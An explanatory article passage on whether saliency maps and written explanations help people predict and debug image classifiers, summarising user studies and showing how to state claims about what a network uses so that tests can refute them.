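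The network was wrong on two thirds of the pictures. A person who knew every correct label and assumed that the network did too would therefore predict all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. People without explanations came fairly close to that:

| Share of the network's answers that people predicted | Network right | Network wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
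| Maps and helpful examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The more familiar people were with the categories, the better they predicted the network's correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes. They evidently expected the network to do well on the images they found easy themselves. Seeing the attribution maps weakened this effect. For example, the network labeled one photograph of a barn "flagpole", and a clue to this mistake was that the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building.

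The overall gain of about five points depends on the share of the network's answers in the experiment that were wrong. If the network had been right on three quarters of the pictures, and people had predicted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, they would have scored 0.75 · 85.3 + 0.25 · 32.5 = 72.1% without explanations and 70.2% with them. The explanations made people more suspicious of the network, which helps only if the network is wrong often enough.

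### When the map falls where people expect

In both experiments, maps helped when they made people doubt that the network had judged the image the way they would. A map that is bright on the dog's face does not raise that doubt.

Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that the network uses the arrangement of the face, and gives a probability of 20% to the alternative that it uses the short fur there. Either way, the map has a 90% chance of being bright on the face. After seeing a bright face, the viewer's belief in the arrangement should be

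0.8 · 0.9 / (0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.9) = 0.8,

which is exactly what it was before. But a viewer who only compares the map with their own drawing never considers the fur, and the close match feels like confirmation.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this confirmation bias. They had 136 people judge a model's answers to questions about short texts, and showed them different kinds of explanations. Some participants saw words highlighted by an attribution method, and others saw words that people had highlighted. The human highlights contained no information about the model's calculations, yet participants found them more helpful for explaining its answers. Participants who trusted the model and its explanations more also did worse at the task. This was partly due to the experiment's design, because half the answers were wrong, which gave distrustful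 participants an advantage.

People also judge a map by aspects of its appearance that are unrelated to whether it accurately describes the network. According to *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), people accept a map that covers more than the object more readily than one that covers less, and they are more likely to approve of maps with mostly very high or very low values.

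### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. They ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in all. In one task, people saw a picture with an explanation of the network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the category names so that people had to rely on the explanation. They tested Grad-CAM and BagNet maps, as well as two networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, that match parts of a picture with pieces of training pictures.

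| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. That may be right, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so people may have tended to answer "correct" whatever they saw.

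Their other main task avoids this problem. People saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they picked correctly 51.2% of the time when the network's top prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

When people were told the category names, these figures were slightly lower, at 49.2% and 27.2%, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a name may make people prefer the map that best covers the named object. If so, someone who knows that the label is "basset" may be slightly worse at judging the map than someone who doesn't.

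### Snow behind the wolves

An explanation can also show that a classifier made its prediction for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

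In "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten answers from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight answers were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten answers, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

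No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from extra time to think. But 13 more students noticed the cue, and it seems unlikely that a second look alone would have done that. Snow is an easy case, however, because it has a name and lies outside the animal, so the map doesn't match what people would draw for either "wolf" or "husky". If the classifier had relied on the fur between the eyes, the map would have been bright on the face and probably wouldn't have worried anyone.

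Maps also tend to miss a cue that is absent from the picture, like the watermark that Google PAIR's unmarked cats lack. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training pictures, and then labelled a sheep without the patch "cow". The researchers found the cause by finding the training pictures that most influenced the answer. Those pictures showed sheep with the patch.

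*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a larger series of experiments, with 1,150 participants, that also included a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. People studied a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers to new pictures. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

### When maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. (The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies had mixed results.)

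Maps helped most consistently in tasks like the one with the snow, where people had to find out whether a network relied on something it shouldn't. They also helped people learn how a network told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help people predict when a network would confuse two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps for both answers looked almost the same. Maps may also be little help with dog breeds, where the map may be bright on the head whichever breed the network chooses.

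Maps seldom helped people who had to classify the pictures themselves. In one study, people estimating the ages of faces did no better with a proper map than with a distorted one. Even when maps help people find a bias, they may stop looking too early. In interviews, some AI developers looked no further once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples.

Nearly all these studies used pictures, so participants could use what they already knew about the objects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by using meaningless artificial line graphs. A simulated AI sorted the graphs into two classes, and a heatmap was meant to mark the section that determined its answer. For some of the 200 participants the heatmap was completely correct, while for others it overlapped the right section by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback,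 participants predicted the AI's answers to 20 new graphs.

Participants predicted the AI's answers less well when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than guessing. Some people predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

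Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the heatmaps were completely correct, so asking people whether a map makes sense is a poor way to test it. Researchers still do this in recent studies. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants learned the correct label and then chose the "clearest and most accurate explanation" from several heatmaps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps made them trust a classification. People can't tell whether a heatmap is accurate by looking at it, so their answers may largely measure how well the map fits what they expected. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) measured that fit explicitly by having people mark the relevant parts of a painting before they ranked the maps.

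### Explanations in words

A vision-language model can generate a reason for its answer, such as "I can tell it's a basset from its face", so the viewer doesn't have to supply one. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer, and a fluent sentence may be only plausible.

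*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to judge a model's answer without seeing the picture, as a blind user might. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, and cited a clock on a building and the shadows. The explanation sounded sensible, but it left out the time on the clock, and the shadows didn't match the model's description.

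The researchers scored each explanation on visual fidelity and contrastiveness. For visual fidelity, a language model turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, a vision-language model answered them, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The noon explanation scored 0.50 and 0.57, for a product of 0.29. Seeing the combined scores made people 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging the model's answers and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 percentage points.

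These scores help people judge whether an answer is correct, but they don't measure whether the explanation is faithful. The explanation "It has a long muzzle and droopy eyes" could be true of the basset and rule out every other breed, even if the model had relied on the coat.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model's behaviour. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a test in which Javadov and colleagues compared a model's explanation of how much it depended on an input, such as the picture, with its behaviour when they removed that input. The same approach would work for a face. If the explanation indicates that the model needed the face, the researcher can cover the face and run the model again.

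When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the words themselves can affect the answer. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a false statement about the picture at the start of ten models' reasoning. On questions about natural scenes that the models could otherwise answer, they got 94% right after a statement with no content but only 50% after a false one, although the picture was still available. When the evidence was text instead of a picture, they got 86% right. If a model's reasoning mentions a dog's face, that sentence may therefore influence the label even if there is no face in the picture.

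Written descriptions can also reveal an unexpected cue if they are based on studying the classifier. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures and descriptions of what a classifier responds to. For one classifier's "dog sled" category, none of the five most important features included a sled.

### Claims about game-playing agents

Researchers also read reasons into maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on attribution maps in 11 papers on programs that learn to play video games from the picture on the screen. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the program was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

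Some of the claims could hardly be tested at all. One paper stated that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues couldn't see what observation would count against that. They recommend a fixed form for such claims: a certain thing is bright on the map, so the program has learned to represent something in particular, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this kind by changing the games:

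- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map was bright on a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the wall sideways, gap included, the brightness around the gap changed considerably.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the map was bright on the displayed score, as if the program used it as a guide. Falsifying the score made the program play worse, by an amount that depended on the kind of change, but the map stayed much the same.
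- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as if the program watched for nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

The Breakout test measured the map, not where the program sent the ball, so the program may still aim at some gaps. The example of the score is the most useful one for classifiers. The map correctly suggested that the program used the score, but didn't show how. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are good for suggesting explanations but poor at establishing them.

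### Stating a claim about faces so that it can fail

"The network looks at the dog's face" has the same weakness as the claim about the diver. If covering the face makes no difference, its defender can say that the fur was enough this time. If a scrambled face works as well as an intact one, the defender can say that the network looks at the parts of the face. To rule out such escapes, the claim has to name the change to the picture, the control image and the predicted effect. Here are four versions for a network that classifies dog breeds:

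| Claim | Change to the picture | Control image | Predicted effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network needs the face | Cover the face, in several ways | Cover an equally large part of the body in the same ways | Falls at least 20 points further than with the control |
| The face is enough | Remove everything except the face | Keep only an equally large part of the body | Stays above 70%, and at least 20 points above the control |
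| The network uses the arrangement of the face | Shuffle pieces of the face, each big enough to hold a whole eye | Shuffle equally large pieces of the flank | Falls at least 10 points further than with the control |
| The network uses the fur on the face | Smooth the fur but leave the eyes, nose and outline alone | Smooth an equally large area of fur on the flank | Falls at least 10 points further than with the control |

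The thresholds are only examples, but the researcher has to choose them before running the test, and the test has to use pictures other than those that suggested the claim. If the first claim fails, the network may still use the face. Repeating the test with the rest of the coat hidden would help show whether it does.

The control images matter because any alteration may disturb a network. Shuffling a face, for example, also creates unnatural seams, as does shuffling the flank. Without a scrambled control, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL had looked almost equally prone to detecting human faces in objects.

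A test like the third one can do what the map could not. Take the viewer who was 80% sure that the network used the arrangement and gave the fur 20%. Suppose the predicted fall has a 90% chance of appearing if the network uses the arrangement, but only a 20% chance if it uses the fur, because shuffling leaves most of the fur intact. If the fall doesn't appear, the viewer's belief in the arrangement should drop to

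0.8 · 0.1 / (0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.8) = 0.33.

If it does appear, the belief should rise to 0.95. The bright patch on the face left it at 0.8.

Published claims can often be reworded so that they can be tested. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) found that networks' heatmaps for happy faces were bright on the lower part of the face, and concluded that the networks were "likely focusing on the smile". A testable version is that replacing the smile with the same person's neutral mouth lowers the score for "happy" by at least 30 points more than replacing it with another of that person's smiles does. This could easily prove false, since the network that detected celebrities' smiles could also use the eyes and dimples.

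Programs can now do some of this work. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes several hypotheses about a classifier's biases and tests them on pictures before reporting a conclusion. The agent's instructions give the example of a classifier that should recognise dogs but gives white ones higher scores. Anyone can check whether this is true by recolouring the same dog and comparing the scores.
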